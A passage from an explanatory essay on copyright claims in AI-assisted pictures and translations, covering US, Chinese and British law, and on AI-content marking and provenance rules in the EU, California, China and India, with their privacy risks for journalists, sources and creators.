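| Writing the prompt | Conveys ideas and gives no rights in the picture | None that would change the result |
| Setting the seed and guidance | No authorship | None that would change the result |
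| Generating from the sketch | Protected only where her drawing is still recognisable | Sketch and generated picture side by side |
| Choosing one of four pictures | Not authorship on its own | None that would change the result |
| Repainting the face | Protected if it is at least slightly creative | Layered file, or a manifest that marks the region |
| Adding the lettering | Words and plain lettering excluded, but the layout may qualify | Layered file |

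She could register the cover if she claimed the drawing, the repainted face and perhaps the layout, and disclaimed the rest. The Office asks only for a brief statement that the work contains AI-generated material, without a list of tools or percentages. The disclaimer is required if the AI-generated part is more than trivial, as it clearly is here.

Her sketch is the most uncertain entry. If the generated woman has the same position, pose and window frame as the drawn woman, the picture resembles *Rose Enigma*, but if the model followed the sketch only loosely, she can claim only the face and the layout. A manifest that lists the sketch as an input would prove that she supplied it, but the examiner would still have to compare the two pictures.

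Under the Office's rules, anyone may copy the other customer's picture, however complete his record is, and this would still be true if he had written six hundred more prompts.

The novelist has a stronger copyright claim than a reader might infer from the watermark on her translation. The English text contains her characters, plot and scenes, and arguably her sentences in another language. Anyone who copied it would be copying the Polish novel, in which she has full copyright. Her claim would exclude only the model's choice of English words.

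### China, where missing records have lost cases

Chinese courts have been more willing to protect pictures made with prompts. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court decided *Li v. Liu*, a case about a picture of a young woman that Li had made with Stable Diffusion. Liu had used it without permission to illustrate a poem online. The court held that Li's choice and ordering of prompts, his settings and his successive adjustments reflected his own aesthetic judgement. It recognised him as the author and awarded him 500 yuan.

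Li showed the Beijing court how he made the picture and that changing the prompts or settings gave different results. The court took this as evidence that his choices had made a difference. In the United States, this kind of demonstration would count against him because it suggests that the machine determines the expression.

Two later claimants lost because they couldn't produce such a record. In a case decided in Zhangjiagang in 2025, a designer sued over Midjourney pictures of children's chairs shaped like butterflies. She could neither reproduce the pictures nor supply original records of how she had adjusted and selected them, and the court found no protectable work. In a case over a picture of a cat pendant that year, the Beijing Internet Court refused to accept the claimant's reconstruction, made after the dispute began, as proof of the original process. By contrast, a court in Changshu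 protected a picture of a heart-shaped building after examining how its maker had revised the prompts and edited the result in Photoshop.

These lower-court decisions do not bind other Chinese judges, but they suggest that people who make pictures with AI should save the generation recipe at the time. In the cat pendant case, a manifest with a trusted time-stamp would have been far better evidence than a reconstruction. Even a flawless record of a single casual prompt might not be enough, because the judges looked for the claimant's own creative input.

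### Britain's rule for works without an author

When a computer generates a work without a human author, British law treats the person who makes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as its author, under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. Protection lasts 50 years from the end of the year in which the work was made, instead of the usual 70 years after the author's death.

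As worded, the rule might protect the other customer's picture, since he opened the program and typed the line. But the company that built and ran the model also made arrangements, and arguably more of them. In a 2006 case about a pool video game, the High Court held that the author of the frames on the screen was the person who wrote the game, not the player. A modern image model gives its users far more freedom than that game did, so the comparison is uncertain. The rule also conflicts with the general requirement that a work be original, meaning its author's own intellectual creation, which a work without an author can hardly be.

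For this rule, a record would need to show who chose the model, supplied the inputs and ran the process, which is much easier to document than creative control. The rule's future is doubtful, because in a consultation from December 2024 to February 2025 the government said it would prefer to abolish the protection unless it saw evidence that the rule encouraged people to create. The section remains law unless Parliament repeals it.

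### Whether authorship is the right question

Some scholars think it is a mistake to look for a human author. The law professor Ryan Abbott, who represented Thaler, asked the Supreme Court in his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* whether a work can have copyright without a "traditional authorial contribution" from a person. He and Elizabeth Rothman argue in academic work that copyright exists to benefit the public by encouraging people to produce and distribute new works. On this argument, if a company would invest in useful AI-generated films only when it could stop others from copying them, the law should protect the films, whether a person or a machine chose the camera angles.

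In *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down*, Mark Lemley, another law professor, observes that a user's creative work may consist mainly of asking for the right thing. Traditional copyright protects expression but not ideas, so it fits badly when the person supplies the idea and the machine supplies the expression.

The U.S. Copyright Office replies that the US Constitution promotes progress by offering incentives to human authors. In *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), Shira Perlmutter, who heads the Office, says that protecting expression determined by a machine would undermine the constitutional goals of copyright. A model can produce millions of pictures, and if each had an owner, human illustrators would face more competition and more risk of being sued. The Office also rejected a shorter, weaker right designed for AI output.

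Abbott's case depends on evidence that too few AI-generated works would exist without copyright. That is hard to believe for pictures, since so many people already publish them without protection, though it may be true of some expensive productions. Lemley's observation is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't follow that writing a prompt should give someone a right in the result. Such a right would come close to letting people own ideas, such as a woman at a lit window. If a legislature dropped the authorship requirement, records would still matter for deciding who gets the right, as they do under the British rule.

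### Proving facts and meeting the test

A record can settle disputes about what happened, such as whether the illustrator's sketch came before the generated picture. US federal evidence rules make this easier by letting a qualified person certify that a digital copy is authentic, usually by comparing hashes. That person does not have to testify before someone disputes the copy's authenticity. The other side can still argue that the file's contents are false.

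Whether the proven facts amount to authorship is a legal judgement, and more detail may not affect it. Nobody in *Allen* disputes that Allen used 624 prompts. If Allen had disclosed their full text, the Copyright Office could have compared the last prompt with the picture. But the missing text mattered less than the Office's position that any description would have left major elements for the model to fill in.

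Cryptographic proof can even count against a copyright claim. The seed-based scheme works best for pictures that depend most on chance, and the Office does not consider the user the author of elements that the machine randomised.

A federal appeals court has said that, in judging originality, "we look only at the final product, not the process", and the Office quotes this passage to show that Allen's effort doesn't count. Process records are still relevant because examiners cannot see from a finished picture which parts a person made. They need the history to trace each part of the expression to its source before judging whether the human parts are original.

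### Employment and contracts

Even a complete record of who made what may point to the wrong owner. Keirsey made the choices in *American Cheese*, but according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, the legal author is his employer, Invoke. Under the American work-made-for-hire doctrine, an employer counts as the author of what employees create as part of their jobs. Under British law, the employee is the author, but the employer is normally the first owner.

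If the illustrator is an employee of a design studio, the rights in her sketch and repainting probably belong to the studio from the start. If she is a freelancer in the United States, she keeps them unless she signs a written transfer, or the cover falls into one of a few categories of commissioned work and both sides agree in writing to treat it as made for hire. Paying her fee does not by itself give the publisher the copyright.

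Neither an identity assertion nor a PROV graph can settle any of this, because neither shows whether she was an employee or what she signed. The image company may also promise her, in its terms of service, any rights it has in the output, but a contract cannot create copyright in a picture that the law doesn't protect. Claims by the painters whose work was used to train the model are separate, and obtaining a registration would not resolve them.

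A publisher that wants to know who owns the cover should therefore keep the contract with the file. A signed assertion could contain part of the contract, or a hash of the signed agreement, so that the parties can later show which version they meant.

### When the record helps the other side

A full record may weaken the claim of the person who kept it. If the illustrator registers the whole cover without a disclaimer and then sues a copier, the copier's lawyers can use her first manifest to show that a model generated most of the cover. The Office began to cancel its original registration of *Zarya of the Dawn* after discovering that the application had not disclosed the use of Midjourney. American courts can disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information that would have led the Office to refuse registration. Courts excuse honest mistakes about the facts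 or the law, but a detailed log makes it harder to claim a mistake about the facts.

If a recorded prompt asks for a close imitation of a particular painting, the painter's lawyers may use it as evidence that the resemblance was deliberate.

An accurate claim is safer, but the record still limits it. A competitor who wants to reuse the picture can check the regions marked in the manifest, leave out the face and her composition, and copy the lamplight and the texture of the wall.

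## What laws require to be recorded, and what a record may reveal about its user

The illustrator kept the record for her own protection, but a competitor can use it to copy the lamplight in her picture. The stranger who recognises her own face on the cover wants to know whom to complain to, and a court may want the prompts. The illustrator might be willing to show her prompts to a judge but not to every customer in a bookshop. Until recently, software companies decided how much of this information a record contained, but several governments now have rules about it.

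### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the EU AI Act sets separate duties for providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system professionally. Providers must put a machine-readable mark in synthetic text, images, video and sound, and make sure people can detect it. Deployers must tell the public about deepfakes and some kinds of published text, in a form people can see or hear without special tools.

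The provider's mark has to show only that AI generated or manipulated the content. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), providers do not have to keep a full history of the content's origin and changes, although they may use one to comply. The duty focuses on how the content came about, "not on who created the content", and providers should not process information about the creator for marking and detection. The required mark is therefore very close to the minimal mark. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

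A provider may leave the mark off if the system only helps with standard editing or does not substantially change the user's input. The European Commission's examples are grammar correction, format conversion, noise reduction and translation. A summary needs a mark, and so does a photograph in which a model has replaced a face. Source code falls outside the duty. Because translation is exempt, the law does not require a mark on the novelist's English translation. Claude's watermark could still be in it, because the exception does not forbid providers to add one.

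### What the code of practice adds

Providers can show compliance by following the code of practice that the European Commission published in June 2026. For most media, the code requires marking the content with both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The metadata must indicate whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated, and include a timestamp if the system has access to the time.

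The two layers also apply to text in a container that can hold metadata, such as a PDF or a Word document. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, needs only a watermark, or none if it is shorter than 200 tokens. Web pages are hard to classify because the code's glossary treats an HTML file as a container but the text shown on a website as free-form.

Everything else about the content's origin is voluntary:

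| Information | Status under the code |
|---|---|
| Whether AI generated or manipulated the content | Required |
| Name of the AI system and of its provider | Encouraged |
| Time of generation or manipulation | Encouraged |
| Type of change, such as removing an object | Encouraged |
| Model identifier and version number | Allowed |
| Fingerprint or log of outputs | Allowed as a supplement, but not sufficient alone |

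Leaving the provider out of the record is hard in practice, because the signing certificate usually identifies the company even if the name field is empty.

The code sets stricter conditions for logs than for the other options. A provider that keeps a log may store only outputs, must give users control over what it logs and for how long, and must delete entries that have served their purpose. The code also states that it creates no "general commitment to log, monitor, or retain prompts". This protects the illustrator from a company that might cite the code as a reason to keep everything she types, but it also means she cannot count on the company to have her prompt when she needs it for a dispute.

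Other provisions would help her more directly. If she uploads a sketch that already has a manifest, a company that has signed the code must try to preserve the sketch's metadata markings. The company may retire a detector only if its replacement can also read the old marks. If the company closes, it must give the detector to the authorities so they can still check its older output.

### Dates, signatories and enforcement

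Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Nobody has to label content generated before August.

By the next deadline, 2 February 2027, companies that follow the code must make their watermark detectors work together. They can let a shared tool send queries to each company's detector, add a public "signpost" to the content that shows which detector to use, or build a joint detector. Any of these would reduce the need to test one report with several companies' tools, but would not make the text watermarks stronger.

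The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories to the code on 18 November 2026, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the provider section, but Midjourney had not. A company that does not sign must still obey Article 50. The authorities expect it to explain how its own measures comply, for example by comparing them with the code, and it will probably receive more requests for information.

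National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems integrated into the largest platforms and search engines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms. Anyone who thinks a company has broken the rules can complain. In early December 2026, the marking duty had applied to systems that predate August for only a few days, so there was still very little enforcement to judge it by.

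### Who has to label the cover

If the illustrator is a freelancer, she is probably the deployer, because she works professionally. If she works for a studio, only the studio is the deployer. The European Commission does not treat a company that orders an advertisement from an agency as a deployer, and a publisher that commissions the cover but leaves the choice of tools to her is in much the same position. The publisher could be a deployer if it had her use the image model on its behalf and under its control.

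Whoever the deployer is, the cover needs a visible label only if it is a deepfake. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission interprets "existing" broadly enough to include a person who could plausibly exist. Few people would mistake a picture that looks like an oil painting for a photograph of a real event, so her cover probably falls outside the definition. However, under the guidelines, artworks count as objects and authenticity depends partly on how something was created, so an AI picture that passes for a scanned oil painting might count as a deepfake of a painting. A publisher that wants to be safe could add a disclosure to the copyright page.

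The largest gap in accountability concerns private users. The labelling duty does not apply to purely personal use, which under the guidelines includes deepfakes that people make in a personal capacity and post on social media. A man who posts a fake video of his neighbour for no payment therefore does not have to label it under Article 50. The provider's hidden mark should still be there, but it does not identify him. A platform that only hosts the video is not a deployer either, though the Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks. The neighbour would have to rely on other laws, such as privacy or defamation law, and identify him some other way.

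### Works of art, and text that an editor answers for

Deepfakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works need a less obtrusive disclosure that does not spoil the work. Under the code, an exhibition can print the notice on a leaflet or entrance ticket, and a film can put it in the credits. The code accepts closing credits, but it also requires disclosure no later than the first exposure. Viewers would already have seen the deepfake by the closing credits, so an opening notice would be safer.

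This exception does not cover content that only looks creative. If a video both informs and entertains, the European Commission wants it to be treated as informative and to carry the normal label. Neither calling something a work in this context nor labelling it affects copyright.

Deployers must disclose that text is AI-generated or manipulated only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or the environment. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A fantasy novel isn't published to inform the public on such matters, so the novelist's book needs no label, whether or not she checked the translation.

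The review must address substance and include at least fact-checking, so a spelling check is not enough. If a newspaper's editor approves an article and someone then has a model rewrite part of it, the exception no longer applies. The public must also be able to find out who is responsible and how to contact them.

A reader of such an article may never learn that a model drafted it but can find out who is responsible for it, which is probably more useful if the article makes a false medical claim. Under the code, organisations without an established editorial process should write down their review policy and name the person responsible, but they need not document each review. An inspector could therefore find a sound policy but no evidence that anyone had read the article. The code allows publishers to record more about the review and the model's part in the text, and those that expect disputes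 would be wise to do so.

### California, China and India

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, then amended it in 2025 and postponed its start to 2 August 2026. The act covers providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users. China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory technical standard. India added its requirements to its rules for online intermediaries, effective 20 February 2026.

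| Rules | Content | What the hidden record must contain | Whom it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Text, images, video, sound | That AI generated or manipulated the content | Nobody by law, but usually the provider if it follows the code |
| California | Images, video, sound | Provider's name, system's name and version, date and time, unique identifier | Provider |
| China | Text, images, video, sound, virtual scenes | That the content is AI-generated, provider's name or code, reference number | Provider, and any platform that adds its own entry |
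| India | Realistic images, video and sound | Unique identifier for the tool, as far as technically feasible | Company that offers the tool |

None of these rules requires the record to contain a prompt, a seed, a reference picture, a list of human edits or the user's name. Lawmakers have so far sided with supporters of the minimal mark. They leave it to the illustrator and her software to record the evidence that would help her with a copyright claim.

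A unique identifier can reveal more than the table suggests, because a provider that keeps a list linking identifiers to accounts can use it to find the user. California's law distinguishes personal provenance data, which can reasonably be linked to a particular user, from system provenance data, which cannot. A provider's free detection tool must show any system provenance data it finds in a file but must not show personal provenance data.

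### Where the record leads, and who answers

In California, the record identifies the provider, who faces a penalty of $5,000 per violation if the record is missing. Each day counts as a new violation. Providers must also offer users a visible label, but the Act does not require users to apply it. From January 2027, large platforms must show users whether a file has provenance data in a recognised format, and must not knowingly remove such data where they can technically avoid it. This would directly address social media apps' stripping of metadata. Anyone who misuses a picture is liable under other laws, but the record alone will not identify them.

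China's rules come closest to making a work traceable to an individual. The file's metadata must include the name of the service that generated the content. When someone uploads the file to a platform, the platform checks the metadata, adds a visible notice, and writes its own name or code and a reference number into the file. Users must declare any AI-generated content they post. The provider, platform and user can each be held responsible for their own part. Separate rules from 2022 require services that generate such content to verify users' real identities before letting them publish. A user can ask for a file without a visible label, but the provider must first make the user accept responsibility for labelling it, and then keep a log of the transaction for at least six months. So although the metadata do not name the user, officials can use them to find a provider or platform that knows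 who the user is.

India's hidden record points to the company whose tool made the content. The largest social media platforms must ask users to declare synthetic content before posting it, and must use technical means to check the declaration. A platform that neglects these duties risks losing its legal immunity for what its users post. Platforms must also warn users that a violator's identity may be disclosed to the victim where the law permits. The neighbour in the fake video would therefore have a clearer way to identify the culprit in India than under Article 50 in Europe, provided that the platform has his real name.

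The European record also identifies the provider, if it identifies anyone. The provider is responsible for missing marks and the deployer for missing labels. These duties cover only disclosure. Labelling a defamatory video correctly does not make it lawful, and a missing label does not prove that anyone made the video to deceive.

### A source in the metadata

The strongest objections to detailed records concern people who have done nothing wrong. *Human Rights In Standards* (2025) describes how WITNESS, which helps people use video to defend human rights, chose to help develop C2PA's standard from an early stage. Its later report, *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, examines how provenance systems could assist surveillance if they lack proper safeguards.

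Mike Masnick's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, in Techdirt, discusses the report and quotes a passage in which journalists, human rights defenders and documentary filmmakers are the people most at risk. The report warns that the technology links identity to content "with cryptographic precision", that the records build up into profiles of people's behaviour, and that regulators' approval makes all this harder to contest. People who only view the content are also exposed, because checking a file can leave a record of who checked it.

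A file can identify someone without containing a name. Suppose a clerk films an officer beating a prisoner in the yard of a police station and sends the clip to a newspaper. Her phone has signed the video and recorded the phone's model, the time and the location. The newspaper publishes the original file so that readers can verify it. Twelve of the three hundred people who work at the station own that model, and the door log shows that only two of them were near the yard at that minute. Because the record is signed, the clerk cannot plausibly say that somebody altered the time.

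If a camera signs every picture with the same certificate, anyone who collects the pictures can tell that they came from one device. If a photographer posts one picture under her own name and others anonymously, the named picture is enough to identify her as the photographer of the rest. Google designed its Pixel 10 phones to avoid this by using a new key and certificate for each picture.

Newsrooms can cause the same harm by accident. *Privacy Vulnerabilities in C2PA Content Provenance Systems*, which examines how news publishers would use the standard, warns that reporters and photographers in the field may face physical danger if the metadata disclose their identity, location or equipment. An editor who keeps every manifest intact, which is good practice for authenticity, may publish the details that a source asked the newspaper to hide.

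Companies that confirm identities hold another sensitive record. An identity claims aggregator could use the requests it receives to build a dated list of a photographer's output, even if the published files show only a pseudonym. A government could obtain that record with a court order, without breaking any encryption.

### How far the objection reaches

Masnick does not conclude that watermarking is wrong, and WITNESS wants safeguards on provenance records rather than an end to them. Defenders of C2PA can reply that the standard makes names and locations optional. That is a fair answer for the illustrator, who has time to check her painting program's settings, but it helps the clerk much less. People who film a beating use whatever settings the phone came with, so the defaults will matter more to her than rights written into a specification.

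The objection also applies to some records much more than others. A mark that states only "AI generated this" would have revealed almost nothing about the clerk, and her genuine video would not have carried it. Article 50 does not require cameras to sign anything. The concern is that laws on AI marking encourage companies to install signing systems throughout their products, and that these systems can record far more than the law requires. California has gone further by requiring cameras and phones first produced for sale there from 2028 to include an option, on by default, to record the manufacturer, the device and the time in every picture. The law does not require the owner's name, but most of the harm to the clerk came from the model and the time.

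The World Privacy Forum's 2025 report on C2PA notes that some users of the standard want creators' identities always attached to their work to protect their rights, while others disagree. Both positions are reasonable for the people who hold them. An illustrator loses commissions when her name is removed from a picture, but a source may be jailed if a picture identifies her. A single compulsory rule about names would harm one of them.

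### What a prompt gives away

Prompts raise a separate problem because people write them as if nobody else will read them. Someone designing a memorial card may type the name of a dead child and how he died. A lawyer may paste in a client's letter, and a company may describe an unannounced product. Reference files can be worse, since a user may upload a photograph of a friend who never agreed to appear in the metadata. C2PA suggests asking for the writer's consent, but that consent does not cover the client or the friend.

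Some people also see their prompts as part of their craft, as Allen did when he refused to give his to the Copyright Office. If the illustrator's manifest contained her full recipe, a rival could generate similar pictures within minutes.

She can keep the prompt private and still fix it in the record. Her software can store

H(prompt, random number)

where H is a hash function, and she keeps the prompt and the random number herself. In a dispute she shows both to the court, which can check them against the manifest. The random number is necessary because many prompts are short enough to guess. Without it, a rival could hash a few million likely phrases, such as "woman at a lit window, oils", until one matched. The price is that ordinary readers learn nothing about her instructions, and if she loses the random number, she loses the proof.

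### Removing or covering up personal details

The simplest remedy is redaction, C2PA's term for removing assertions, which would let the newspaper delete the location from the clerk's video before publishing it and leave the rest of the record intact. But redaction does not affect copies that have already left the newspaper, and the required declaration that something was removed may attract attention. The claim also keeps the deleted assertion's hash. If the assertion contained one of forty photographers' names, anyone with the list could try each name until the hash matched, unless the software had mixed random data into the assertion when it wrote it.

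Redaction also does not hide the signer's certificate, which readers need to check the signature. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) treats this as a separate problem and gives the example of a photographer who documents abuses by a hostile government. She wants readers to know that she works for a news agency but not who she is. The agency does not want to be able to identify her either, because a court could then force it to.

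Cryptographers have designed signatures for cases like this. The agency gives each of its photographers a secret credential. The photographer's software produces a signature which proves that the signer holds one of these credentials, without showing which. Readers check it with the agency's single public key. In some versions the agency keeps a master key that can identify a signer, but that would defeat the purpose here. Without a master key, however, the agency cannot find out which photographer signed a fake, so its whole staff would share the blame. The photographer also gets no public credit for the picture.

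Paquin's other example is a newspaper that receives a signed video from a confidential source. The newspaper can verify the source's signature in private, remove the old manifests and publish the video under its own signature. This needs no new technology and protects the source well, as long as the newspaper keeps the original secure and nothing in the video identifies the source. But readers can no longer check the original manifests, so the video will convince few people who distrust the newspaper.

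Pseudonyms preserve more of the attribution. An illustrator who signs everything as "Marten" can build a reputation and prove that the same person made two covers, and publishers can hire her without readers knowing her legal name. For a photographer at risk, this continuity is dangerous, because one mistake would connect her legal name with all her earlier work under the pseudonym. She could use a new pseudonym for each picture, but then nobody could tell that the same person took them. In either case, somebody must know who she is for her to be paid or sued.

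In the EU's code, the European Commission suggests a more modest remedy. It encourages providers to put any personal information that a user asks to include, or that is strictly necessary, in a separate field from the statement about AI. A platform could then keep the statement and delete the name. This is sensible for the public's purposes, but it makes the creator's credit the easiest part of the record to remove. Until someone removes the name, everyone who receives the file can see it as easily as in any other field.

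The remaining option is to keep the details but restrict who can read them. Wersényi and Koech (2026) consider encrypted metadata for images, and a repository could also hold the full manifest and release it only to approved people. The illustrator could give a key to her publisher and, if necessary, to a court. The record would remain just as useful for attribution if the right people had access. But somebody has to decide who they are, and the key has to outlast the companies involved, since a copyright dispute may come decades after the work. For the clerk, a restricted record may be more dangerous than no record, because the police may be able to demand the key.

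The person who checks a file also needs protection. The code requires a detection service to delete submitted content as soon as the check is finished, and allows it to keep only minimal data for a limited time to prevent abuse. California also restricts what a provider may collect from users of its detection tool. A tool that runs entirely on the user's own computer would protect privacy better, because it would not need to send the file to anyone. Signed metadata can already be checked this way, but text watermarks mostly cannot, because the provider has to keep the key secret.
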